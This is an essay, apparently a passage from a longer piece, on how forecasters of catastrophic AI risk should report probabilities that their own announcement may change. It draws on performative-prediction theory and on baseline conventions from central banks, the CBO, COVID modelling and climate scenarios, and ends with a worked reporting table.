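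Suppose a patient's risk is 12% without statins, but the calculator shows 9% because many similar patients went on to take them. A doctor who compares 9% with the 10% threshold will not offer the drug, even though the patient's risk without it is above the threshold. *Prediction meets causal inference* describes an alternative, which is to estimate the risk as if the treatment did not exist. Farah's 40% is an estimate of this kind. A minister who saw only her expected-response estimate could make the same mistake as the doctor.

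### The case for counting the response

People usually ask for a forecast because they want to know what will happen, and that includes the response. Ord allowed for the response in *The Precipice* for this reason. Forecasts that leave it out also compare poorly with outcomes. Suppose panels like Farah's issued 100 warnings, each giving a 40% chance of a separate disaster, and every warning worked as well as hers. About 40 disasters would be forecast but only about 16 would occur, so judged by their record, the panels would have overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5.

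Overstatement can also misdirect money. If pandemic forecasters count the expected response and AI forecasters don't, a foundation comparing their figures may spend too much on AI and too little on pandemics.

The argument assumes that a response is likely. Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for people's tendency to underestimate how much society will adapt to a danger. Supporters point to predicted mass famines that better farming averted, and to the work that prevented widespread computer failures in 2000. Skeptics answer that major fisheries collapsed even though people could see it happening, and that nobody has collected a representative sample of warnings to see how often people acted on them.

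This dispute affects how much weight the response should get, but does not justify leaving it out. If Farah thinks there is only a 50% chance that governments will react to an announcement of 40%, her credence should be 28%, halfway between 16% and 40%. She should stay at 40% only if she is sure they will ignore her.

The argument also assumes that a published probability should serve as a forecast. Someone who publishes a figure as a warning may reject this.

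### The case for leaving it out

Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge has a 40% chance of collapsing under next week's traffic. She should report 40% to the city, even if she is certain that officials will close the bridge in response. If she allowed for the closure, she would have to report a risk close to zero, which would give them no reason to close it.

This seems right, but the engineer's 40% is a conditional probability, like the 10% in Hinton's comparison with a car, and everyone who reads the letter will understand that. The example shows that a warning should include the risk if people ignore it, but not that this is the overall probability of a collapse, which the engineer herself thinks is close to zero.

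Another argument is that an estimate which counts the response may weaken it. According to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, climate scientists worry that forecasts which allow for society's response will calm the fears that are driving it. Estimates of AI risk may have the same problem. One critic of p(doom) has met people who give a low figure because they think rushing ahead would be so obviously dangerous that humanity will slow down. A listener who hears only the low figure may conclude that there is no need to slow down.

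If Farah announces 25% instead of 40%, the risk ends up at 25% instead of 16%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, those 9 points amount to more than 700 million additional deaths in expectation.

However, the same reasoning would support almost any exaggeration. Announcing 60% would cut the risk to 4%, so if Farah should choose the figure with the best effect, she has no reason to stop at 40%. The argument from effects therefore does not support the no-response figure in particular. It also assumes that a higher figure always produces more useful action, but some readers may give up if the figure is very high.

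Readers may also learn to discount the warnings. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, imagines a basketball coach who tells his players they will win by 15 points. They know he wants them to feel confident, so they subtract 5 to 10 points. Once players expect optimism, a coach who makes no prediction seems to admit that he expects a heavy defeat.

If governments came to expect exaggeration from AI forecasters, they would discount honest forecasts too. Suppose they halved every figure. They would treat Farah's 40% as 20%, and their response would leave a risk of 28%. They would treat an honest 25% as 12.5%, and their response would leave a risk of 32.5%. Rochberg also notes that anyone who uses predictions to influence policy risks their reputation for accuracy.

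### Solving the circle

A forecaster who decides to count the response to her own figure seems to be chasing it in a circle. Farah starts with 40% and realizes that announcing it would bring the risk down to 16%. But if she announces 16%, the response will be weaker and the risk will be about 30%. Announcing 30% would bring it to about 22%, and so on. She can avoid this series of corrections by asking which figure would equal the risk that follows it:

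p = 0.4(1 − 1.5p)

p = 0.4 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.4

p = 0.25

So 25% is Farah's self-consistent figure, meaning an announced probability that remains correct after people have reacted to its announcement.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still come true. A correct public forecast must exist if the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a probability does between 0% and 100%, and varies continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

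Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a pencil and a square. The announced probability runs from 0% to 100% along the bottom of the square, and the probability that results from it runs up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve showing how people react runs from some point on the left edge to some point on the right edge. Anyone who draws it without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal. Farah's curve starts at 40% on the left edge and crosses the diagonal at 25%.

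A self-consistent estimate can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), correcting the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken the result to mean that repeated corrections would lead to the right figure. Suppose that governments react more strongly, cutting the risk by the fraction 2.5*p*. Announcing 40% would then eliminate the risk, and announcing 0% would leave it at 40%, so Farah's corrections would swing between 0% and 40% forever. But 20% is self-consistent, because announcing it would halve the risk from 40% to 20%.

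In a passage that Rochberg quotes, Grunberg and Modigliani also limit what their theorem shows to this conditional claim: if a correct private prediction (one that nobody else hears) is possible, a correct public one is too. Solving the equation will therefore not correct Farah's error if she is wrong about the 40%.

She also has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe her, as *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) emphasizes. If governments only half believe her, and so react half as strongly as she expects, the self-consistent figure is about 31% instead of 25%. The result also doesn't extend easily to more complicated settings. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class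 of data.

### When people act only above a threshold

Suppose instead that governments act only if Farah announces at least 20%, and that their action cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. Any figure of 20% or more is then too high, because governments act and the risk falls to 10%, while any lower figure is too low, because they do nothing and the risk stays at 40%. No figure is therefore self-consistent. On the square, the curve drops from 40% to 10% when her figure reaches 20%, so it never meets the diagonal.

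Such jumps may be common. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think smooth reactions are so unrealistic that the 1954 results rarely apply. A government either signs a treaty or doesn't, and a parliament passes a law or rejects it.

But Farah is unlikely to know the exact threshold. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 15% and 25%. The chance of action then rises smoothly as she raises her figure within that range. If she announces 21.25%, there is a 62.5% chance of action, and the overall risk is 0.625 × 10% + 0.375 × 40%, which is also 21.25%. Because she is uncertain about the threshold, the risk changes continuously with her figure, as the theorem requires. A forecaster can therefore often find a self-consistent figure even when the decision is all or nothing.

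*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who knows the threshold can still be right on average by choosing at random between two figures. Farah could announce 20% with a probability of about 68%, and 19% otherwise. The average announcement and the average risk would then both be about 19.7%. This is a poor way to warn about a catastrophe. Whichever figure she announced would be wrong, since 20% would lead to a risk of 10% and 19% to a risk of 40%. Choosing at random would also nearly double the risk compared with always announcing 20%.

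### Why a self-consistent figure may not be the one to publish

More than one figure may be self-consistent. Suppose that people work hard on AI safety after any announcement up to 40%, leaving a risk of 20%, but give up after any announcement above 60%, leaving a risk of 70%. Both 20% and 70% are then self-consistent. If the resulting risk rises linearly for announcements between 40% and 60%, a third figure, about 53%, is also self-consistent. A panel that published 70% would be accurate, but publishing 20% would be equally accurate and make the world much safer.

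van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a medical version of this danger. A hospital uses a statistical model to decide which patients with advanced cancer should receive radiotherapy. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model still appears to predict survival well.

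Like the matching totals of Forecasters A and B, a self-consistent figure does not show how much action would reduce the risk. If a danger carried a 25% risk that nothing could change, it would have the same self-consistent figure as the danger in Farah's report, but spending money to reduce it would be pointless.

Accuracy is an unreliable guide to whether a prediction is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of treatment decisions, that predictions that are well calibrated both before and after doctors start using them are useless for those decisions, because using them changed nothing. They add that less accurate predictions can be a good sign. Similarly, a warning can turn out to be inaccurate because it led people to prevent the disaster it described.

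Even a forecaster who cared only about a good accuracy score might not announce the self-consistent figure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts can influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally does not match the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose Farah's penalty is the square of the gap between her probability and the outcome (1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't), which is a common scoring method. Her expected penalty is 0.1875 if she announces 25%, but only about 0.177 if she announces 32%, although she expects the risk after that announcement to be 21%. Exaggerating lowers her expected penalty because it makes the catastrophe less likely, and an unlikely event is easier to predict. Nobody could score a forecast after human extinction, but the incentive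 would affect forecasts of smaller AI disasters.

### Presenting the no-response figure as unconditional

If Farah writes that the probability of catastrophe is 40%, all things considered, she is misleading her readers, because she expects the report to bring the risk down to 16%. If she always intended to publish it, her credence was never 40%, even before anyone read the report. She would have believed 40% only if she had planned not to publish.

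She might also reply that readers can recognize a warning. This defense has some support from Rochberg, who observes that "If A isn't done, then B will happen" is often shorthand for something weaker, such as a claim that B will happen without A, but that A will almost certainly be done. The engineer's letter about the bridge works similarly. But readers of p(doom) figures have no such shared understanding. Someone who saw only the numbers could not have known that Christiano's 22% allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover, while Tegmark's 90% assumed no regulation.

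The misunderstanding can lead to bad decisions. An official who thinks a 40% risk will remain after everyone has done their best may conclude that further effort is hopeless. Another may demand a permanent ban on advanced AI when milder measures would have removed most of the risk. Farah can prevent both errors by adding "if nobody responds" to the estimate.

Whether an unconditional 40% is misleading depends on how the forecaster expects governments to respond. Someone who expected governments to ignore every warning could honestly announce 40% without any condition, because assuming no response wouldn't change their estimate.

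### Announcing both figures

Farah could announce that the risk is 40% if nobody responds and add a lower figure for the risk she expects. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* similarly recommends making one forecast that assumes no response and another that assumes countermeasures. This largely answers both sides, because the warning keeps its full force and nobody has to present it as a forecast of what will happen.

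Some circularity remains, because the expected figure depends on which number governments react to. The table shows the self-consistent value of Farah's second figure in three cases, still assuming that governments cut the risk by 1.5 times the probability they react to.

| What governments react to | Self-consistent expected figure |
|---|---|
| The no-response figure of 40% | 16% |
| The midpoint of the two figures | about 21.5% |
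| The expected figure | 25% |

Announcing two figures can also solve the threshold problem, in which no single figure was self-consistent. Farah can say that the risk is 40% if governments do nothing, and that she expects it to be 10%. If governments compare the 40% with their 20% threshold, they will act, and the risk will be 10%, as she said. The solution fails if they compare the 10% with the threshold, because they will then do nothing and face a risk of 40%.

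A low expected figure may also tempt each government to leave the work to the others. Suppose ten governments respond to the 40%, and each contributes an equal share of the 24-point reduction to 16%. If one does nothing while the other nine act, the risk is 18.4%. That government is choosing between 18.4% and 16%, and the 40% is relevant only if all ten are deciding together. The report would also need to state this 2.4-point difference, since it still amounts to about 190 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe is human extinction.

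## How to state the baseline

Farah could publish one figure for the risk if nobody responds and another for the risk she expects. Central banks, budget offices, epidemic modelers and climate researchers have faced a similar choice for decades, because they also forecast outcomes that depend on policy. They settled on different conventions, and readers have misunderstood each one.

### Central banks and their own interest rates

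A central bank forecasts inflation to set interest rates, but inflation depends partly on the rates the bank will set. Its forecast therefore has to include an assumption about its own future decisions. Goodhart (2005), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, compares three such assumptions: that the rate stays where it is, that it follows the path financial markets expect, or that it follows a path the bank's policymakers choose.

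Assuming a constant interest rate is the easiest approach to understand, since people know today's rate. The Bank of England favored it from its first *Inflation Report*, at the end of 1992, until May 2004. The main objection is that people often don't believe the rate will stay constant. In early 2004, for example, the Bank was signaling that it expected to change rates, while its main forecast assumed that it wouldn't.

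Goodhart still saw a benefit in assuming a constant interest rate. Members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee disliked publishing a forecast in which inflation missed its target, so the assumption put pressure on them to change rates promptly. A government that had to publish a business-as-usual estimate of AI risk every year might feel similar pressure, though there is no agreed target for the risk of catastrophe.

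In August 2004 the Bank of England gave precedence to the interest rate path that markets expected. This meant the committee didn't have to agree on a path or commit to one. But Goodhart calls the exercise "incestuous", because traders try to guess what the Bank will do and the Bank then sets rates using their guess. Beyond four quarters ahead, the market path was also a less accurate forecast of the Bank's rate than assuming no change. A baseline that sounds more realistic is therefore not always a better forecast of policy.

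New Zealand's central bank publishes the interest rate path it intends to follow, and Norway and Sweden had adopted the same practice by the time of Goodhart's 2009 article. Many central bankers feared that the public would treat such a path as a promise and accuse them of breaking it when circumstances changed. The economist Lars Svensson replied that this fear underestimates financial markets, and that New Zealand had few problems. An AI company would face the same worry if it published a p(doom) along with the probability that it would pause development, because employees and regulators might treat that probability as a promise to pause.

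In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, points out that the Bank's main forecast is conditional. It takes future interest rates from markets, government budgets from official announcements and energy prices from futures contracts, so it may differ from the Monetary Policy Committee's best guess.

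The Bank stated these assumptions in its reports, but the forecast dominated its communications and drew much attention. Bernanke recommended giving the forecast less emphasis, warning readers clearly whenever the committee disagreed with an assumption, and publishing alternative scenarios beside it. He saw a serious drawback in adjusting other parts of the forecast to offset an assumption the committee rejected, since this would mislead markets about the interest rates the committee thought necessary. A forecaster who writes "assuming no new regulation" but lowers her estimate because she expects regulation misleads readers in the same way.

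Bernanke did not formally recommend that the Bank publish its own intended path. But he dismissed the fear that people would take it as a promise, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*.

The Bank now publishes several scenarios, which readers can also mistake for the limits of what could happen. In July 2026 its central projection put inflation at 2.6% one year ahead, lower than in any of the three scenarios it had published in April, according to Danske Bank's *Bank of England Review* (2026). Readers could make the same mistake with Forecaster A's weak and strong paths if A leaves out a worse or better one.

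### Current law at the Congressional Budget Office

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal spending, revenue and debt on the assumption that current laws generally stay the same. If a tax cut expires in three years, the CBO's baseline includes the expiry, even if everyone expects Congress to extend the cut. The CBO describes the baseline as a neutral benchmark for measuring the effects of new laws and warns that it is not a prediction. If "business as usual" is read this way, the Illinois audits begin on schedule.

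The convention keeps the CBO from having to forecast what Congress will do, which would be awkward for an office that works for Congress. It also makes clear who is responsible for a change, because any departure from the baseline requires a new law. But the baseline can be far from what anyone expects. *The 2012 Long-Term Budget Outlook* gave two figures for federal debt in 2037, and a newspaper could have quoted either as the CBO's projection. Under current law, debt would fall to 53% of national income. If Congress kept extending expiring tax cuts and blocking scheduled spending cuts, it would rise to almost 200%.

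Even a baseline that assumes current law needs exceptions. The CBO assumes that Social Security will pay full benefits after its trust fund runs out, although the law wouldn't allow that. Forecasters who assume current law for AI would need exceptions too, for example if a law gives a regulator wide powers but doesn't say how to use them.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the apparent effect of a policy. In 2025 Congress made permanent many tax cuts that were due to expire. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that, compared with current law, the act containing them would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Senate used a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue, and compared with that baseline the same act reduced deficits.

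A similar reversal could happen in AI policy, with supporters and opponents of a bill both making accurate claims about its effect on risk. Suppose that a law requiring safety audits is due to expire in 2030, and that the risk is 30% if the audits continue and 36% if they end. A bill extends the audits but weakens them, which leaves a risk of 33%. The bill cuts the risk by 3 percentage points relative to current law, but adds 3 points relative to a baseline in which the present audits continue.

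### Epidemic scenarios

On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They estimated about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States with no control measures or spontaneous changes in behavior, a scenario they called "unlikely". Milder measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting the elderly, might halve the deaths, and stricter measures to suppress the virus would reduce them much further.

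The highest figures assume both that governments do nothing and that people keep meeting each other as usual while hospitals fill up. An estimate that assumed inaction only by governments would be lower, because frightened people stay at home without orders. In an AI estimate, "nobody responds" can likewise mean either that governments do nothing or that companies and customers don't react either.

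The scenarios showed how much depended on policy, but many people remembered only the largest number. On March 25, two days after the British government ordered a lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths would probably not exceed 20,000. Some commentators reported that he had abandoned his estimate of half a million. Ferguson answered that the lower number reflected the new measures, not a more optimistic view of the virus. The country passed 20,000 deaths in late April, so the lower estimate was wrong even for the policies Britain adopted.

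The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, tried to separate these two kinds of error. It gave several teams of modelers the same scenarios, usually four at a time, made by combining two uncertain factors, such as how many people got vaccinated and how easily a new variant spread. Every team then estimated cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario over the following months. Because the teams shared their assumptions, any differences between their answers came from their models.

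Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*, compared nearly 1.8 million of these projections with what happened. They first checked whether a scenario's assumptions had stayed close to reality, then how well the models performed while those assumptions held. Scenarios remained realistic for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant made their assumptions wrong. During those periods, a combination of all the models was consistently more reliable than any single one.

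No one can check estimates of human extinction in this way, but forecasters can still adopt the shared scenarios to find out whether they disagree about AI or only about policy. They can also put an expiry date on the policy paths they assume. Assumptions about a virus lasted five months on average, so nobody should expect a description of "present" AI policy to stay accurate for ten years.

### Climate scenarios with and without probabilities

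Climate researchers often use four standard paths for greenhouse gases, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), in which a higher number means a stronger greenhouse effect in 2100. Ord calls the choice of these four somewhat arbitrary. Many of the more dire predictions assume the highest, RCP8.5. Ord said in 2024 that the world was heading for somewhere between the lowest two paths and was clearly not on RCP8.5.

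Many papers and news reports had called the emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that its designers had meant it as a high-risk case. The scenario leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100 and requires a fivefold increase in coal use, while policies already in place pointed to about 3°C. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, arguing that it matched total CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1% and remained useful for planning up to mid-century.

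Both sides could be right about their own periods, since a path can match the past 15 years and still be a poor guide to the next 80. The label "business as usual" hid this difference. A description such as "coal use grows fivefold by 2100" would have let readers judge how likely the path was. For the same reason, AI forecasters should add a description whenever they use "business as usual".

An older dispute was about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios at all. In 2000 the UN's climate panel published 40 emissions scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, complained that policymakers would be left to guess the probabilities, although the scenarios' designers were better placed to estimate them. Readers might treat every scenario as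 equally likely, or notice only the most frightening.

Grübler and Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that emissions depend on human choices, so probabilities assigned to them would differ from those scientists get from repeated measurements. This is a fair warning about how firm such numbers are, but a weaker reason to give none, because a credence doesn't require repeated measurements and readers of a list of scenarios will weight them somehow. If a reader gave A's three paths equal weight, the average risk would be about 22%, which is close to A's 23% only by chance. With Ann's two treaty paths, equal weights would give 17.5% instead of 20%.

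An official body may still have good reasons to leave out the probabilities of different policies. A panel of governments, for example, would find it hard to announce that its own members had a 30% chance of keeping their promises. Individual forecasters don't face this problem, and any p(doom) they have given is already an average across possible policies, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Present conditions and present techniques

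The first proposed replacement for a bare p(doom) comes from *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. The post recommends that people at least separate the probability of doom "all-things-considered" from the probability "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques", and give both numbers. The wording is the post author's, not Yudkowsky's, whose own question is quite different.

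Under this condition, somebody builds superintelligence soon, using today's methods in today's political and commercial circumstances. The answer indicates how hard the problem would be if people had to solve it now, and doesn't depend on a guess about how much wiser they will become.

A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the figure could greatly overestimate the risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 60% if superintelligence is built with the techniques of December 2026 and at 35% if it is built with the techniques developers will actually use, and thinks there is a 70% chance that anyone builds it in the period. The answer to the post's question is 60%, but the overall probability is 24.5% (70% of 35%), assuming no risk without superintelligence. The figure could also underestimate the risk if future techniques made AI systems harder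 to understand.

The commenter had no objection to asking about situations that will never arise, but worried that one person would quote the answer and another would mistake it for a forecast of the "current trajectory". Techniques improve along the current trajectory, so the two differ as a fixed level of safety effort differs from a growing one. The gap between the two estimates varies from large to almost nothing depending on the person, so listeners cannot apply a standard correction.

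This objection seems to rule out using the question alone, but not using it alongside another. Adding a date would also help, since "present techniques" will mean something else in a year.

A narrower condition can be easier to interpret. The essay *Success without dignity* argues that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with essentially no growth in the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI. This condition holds fixed the size and influence of a recognizable group of people. It avoids the objection about techniques because ordinary engineers can keep improving their methods. It is close to the no-further-effort baseline, except that the group keeps working at its present size instead of stopping.

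### Yudkowsky's question about policy

Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" He complains that people with the same p(doom) may have "wildly different models" of how AI works, and that people use the number to identify themselves, like an astrological sign.

His question would expose some of those differences. Of two people who both say 20%, one may be satisfied with compulsory safety tests while the other thinks only a permanent worldwide halt would be enough. A supporter of the question recalled an argument about free speech that made no progress until he proposed specific rules for social media, which he and his opponent quickly agreed on.

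The commenter 1a3orn's first objection was that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means. A UN treaty, a US regulation and a plan that somehow enters the minds of the top 20 people at the top 20 companies are all policies, but very different ones. The 2026 scenario in *Introducing Plan A* avoids this ambiguity by specifying who cooperates and who doesn't. America makes only good choices through 2040, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to.

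1a3orn also asked why a single policy should be enough, when several insufficient ones might work together. Another commenter answered that a combination of policies is itself a policy, which seems right. The word "necessary" is a bigger problem, because if either a treaty or a strict licensing system would prevent extinction, neither is necessary, and the only necessary policy is the awkward "a treaty or licensing". Asking for the smallest sufficient policy would solve this.

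"Prevent" is the hardest word to interpret, since most policies lower a risk without eliminating it. One commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. Another person remembered him saying he would accept any solution that brought the risk down to 50%, but could not find the source. The table shows how Forecaster A would answer at different thresholds, and includes the worldwide halt that A considered earlier.

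| Highest acceptable risk | A's smallest sufficient policy |
|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing beyond today's level of effort |
| 25% | Continued growth in companies' safety efforts |
| 10% | Much faster growth, with government limits on AI development |
| 1% | A worldwide halt |

Forecaster A could honestly give any of these four answers, because Yudkowsky's question without a threshold is as ambiguous as a p(doom) without a baseline. Forecaster B, who thinks the risk is between 21% and 26% on every path, would give the same answer as A for a threshold of 25%, but could not offer any of the first three policies for a threshold of 10%.

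A defender compared the objection to telling someone who wants to fix a door that a new hinge has only some probability of working. In the defender's view, the question is meant to find out how the problem works, and probabilities can get in the way. A critic answered that preventing extinction is much more like preventing Germany from invading France over the next 50 years than like fixing a door. Someone asked how to do this in 1875, 1920 or 1945 would have done better to discuss which policies best supported peace, and how. The critic also saw no virtue in looking for the minimum.

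Two people tried to fix the question by comparing the result with other problems. One suggested a policy after which preventing extinction from AI would no longer be civilization's top priority. The other suggested reducing the risk from AI to about the level of the risk from nuclear war. Either would supply a threshold, but the answer would then also depend on what people think of other dangers.

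Even a precise version of Yudkowsky's question would leave out the chance that anyone adopts the policy. Two forecasters could agree that government limits are the smallest sufficient policy, yet one could put the chance of adoption at 20% and the other at 80%. The question is useful for finding allies, as 1a3orn acknowledged, but we cannot learn from it how likely a catastrophe is.

The best answer also depended on how large a training run AGI would require, which nobody yet knew. One commenter in the discussion thought that a permanent halt, enforced by a treaty between China and the United States, would be sufficient if AGI required models far larger than today's, but that there might be no sufficient policy if a training run costing less than $50 million could produce AGI.

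### Separate figures for danger and strategy

Another commenter mostly wants the probability of a bad outcome for each combination of the underlying facts about misalignment and the strategy people use to reduce the risk. The two-danger example can provide a table of these probabilities.

| | Strong action | No action |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 50% | 80% |
| AI is mildly dangerous | 2% | 5% |

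Unlike the other proposals, this format makes the conditional and intervention readings give the same figure within each cell, because a government's choice cannot reveal a danger that the row has already specified. It also separates technical disagreements from political ones. Two people who accept all four numbers but disagree about the total must have different views about which row or column the world is in.

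To get a total, a forecaster also needs the probability of each combination. The commenter who favors such figures uses them to decide which kinds of future to work on, but still considers "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a reasonable question. So these figures are better seen as support for a p(doom) than as a replacement for it.

Each row should describe something researchers could in principle discover, such as whether ordinary training produces AI systems that hide their aims, rather than just whether safety measures will fail.

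The grid also grows quickly. With three levels of danger and four strategies, someone would have to give 12 risks and 11 probabilities to weight them (the twelfth follows from the rest). Few people would fill it in, and fewer would read it. Rob Bensinger's surveys show the trade-off between detail and ease of use. In 2021 he sent about 117 people working on long-term AI risk only two questions, one of which asked how likely humanity was to lose much of the future's value by "not doing enough technical AI safety research". In 2023 he made a much more detailed chart of people's views. The post calls it too complex to be useful except as an occasional survey.

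### A report for Forecaster A

Forecaster A can combine the best parts of these conventions in one short table, but first has to drop the simplifying assumption that the path governments take is independent of how dangerous AI is. Suppose A gives a 50% chance that AI is very dangerous and a 50% chance that it is mildly dangerous, and expects governments to respond more strongly in the first case.

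| Path | Probability if AI is very dangerous | Risk if very dangerous | Probability if AI is mildly dangerous | Risk if mildly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate | 50% | 35% | 50% | 5% |
| Strong | 30% | 6% | 10% | 2% |

These numbers are A's working, which could go in an appendix. They reproduce the familiar probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% for the three paths, and the familiar risks of 40%, 20% and 5% on learning which path the world took. They also give the risk if someone imposed each path from outside, which is the plain average of the two risks in its row. The published version might look like this:

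*As of December 2026, A's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by the end of 2036 is about 23%.*

| Path from 2027 to 2036 | Probability | Risk on learning that it happened | Risk if imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: companies and governments keep safety efforts at today's level | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Moderate: companies' efforts grow at the present rate, with no new government limits on development | 50% | 20% | 20% |
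| Strong: efforts grow much faster and governments agree to limit the pace of development | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| All paths | 100% | 23% | |

*Laws already passed take effect on schedule on every path. The paths include any response to accidents, and A does not expect this report to affect them. A will review the paths in June 2027.*

The last cell is empty because averaging the imposed risks would give about 26%, which is not A's probability of anything A expects to happen. The final column is for people choosing a policy. If a campaign moved 0.1 of probability from the weak path to the strong one, whether or not AI is very dangerous, it would cut the risk by 4.6 percentage points. The third column would give a cut of only 3.5 points, because the weak path is more likely in worlds where AI is mildly dangerous.

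Anyone who quotes the 40% or the 5% can also copy the description of its path. Doing so would have prevented some of the confusion over the Imperial College figures. A reader who expects a different political response can replace the second column and recalculate. For example, with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% for the three paths, A's third column would give 14.5%. This is only an approximation, because a different political forecast could also change what we should infer about the danger from each path.

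Publishing the path probabilities also makes part of the estimate testable, because observers can see within a few years whether safety efforts have stalled and whether governments have agreed to limits. If A's political forecasts turn out to be inaccurate, readers have a reason to distrust the total. Bernanke recommends a similar check for the Bank of England: rerun an old forecast with the actual interest rates and energy prices, and see how much of the error remains.

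This format replaces one number with ten and needs a definition for each path, so it is too long for a headline or a quick answer at a conference. In those settings, A could say, "About 1 in 4 overall, 40% if safety efforts stay where they are, and 5% if governments agree to limits." This leaves out the deadline and the imposed risks but keeps the information that people most often lose.

The table can also make guesses look like measurements. A may have no good reason to put the risk on the strong path at 5% instead of 3% or 10%, and the difference between 5% learned and 4% imposed is surely too fine for anyone to judge. Ranges would represent A's uncertainty more honestly. If A puts the risk at 25–60% on the weak path, 10–35% on the moderate one and 2–12% on the strong one, the total lies between about 13% and 38%, even with the path probabilities fixed. A bare "23%" rests on the same uncertain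 judgments, but readers can't tell from it which of them matter most. In A's case, the risk on the moderate path matters most, because its range alone moves the total by 12.5 points, compared with 10.5 for the weak path and 2 for the strong one.
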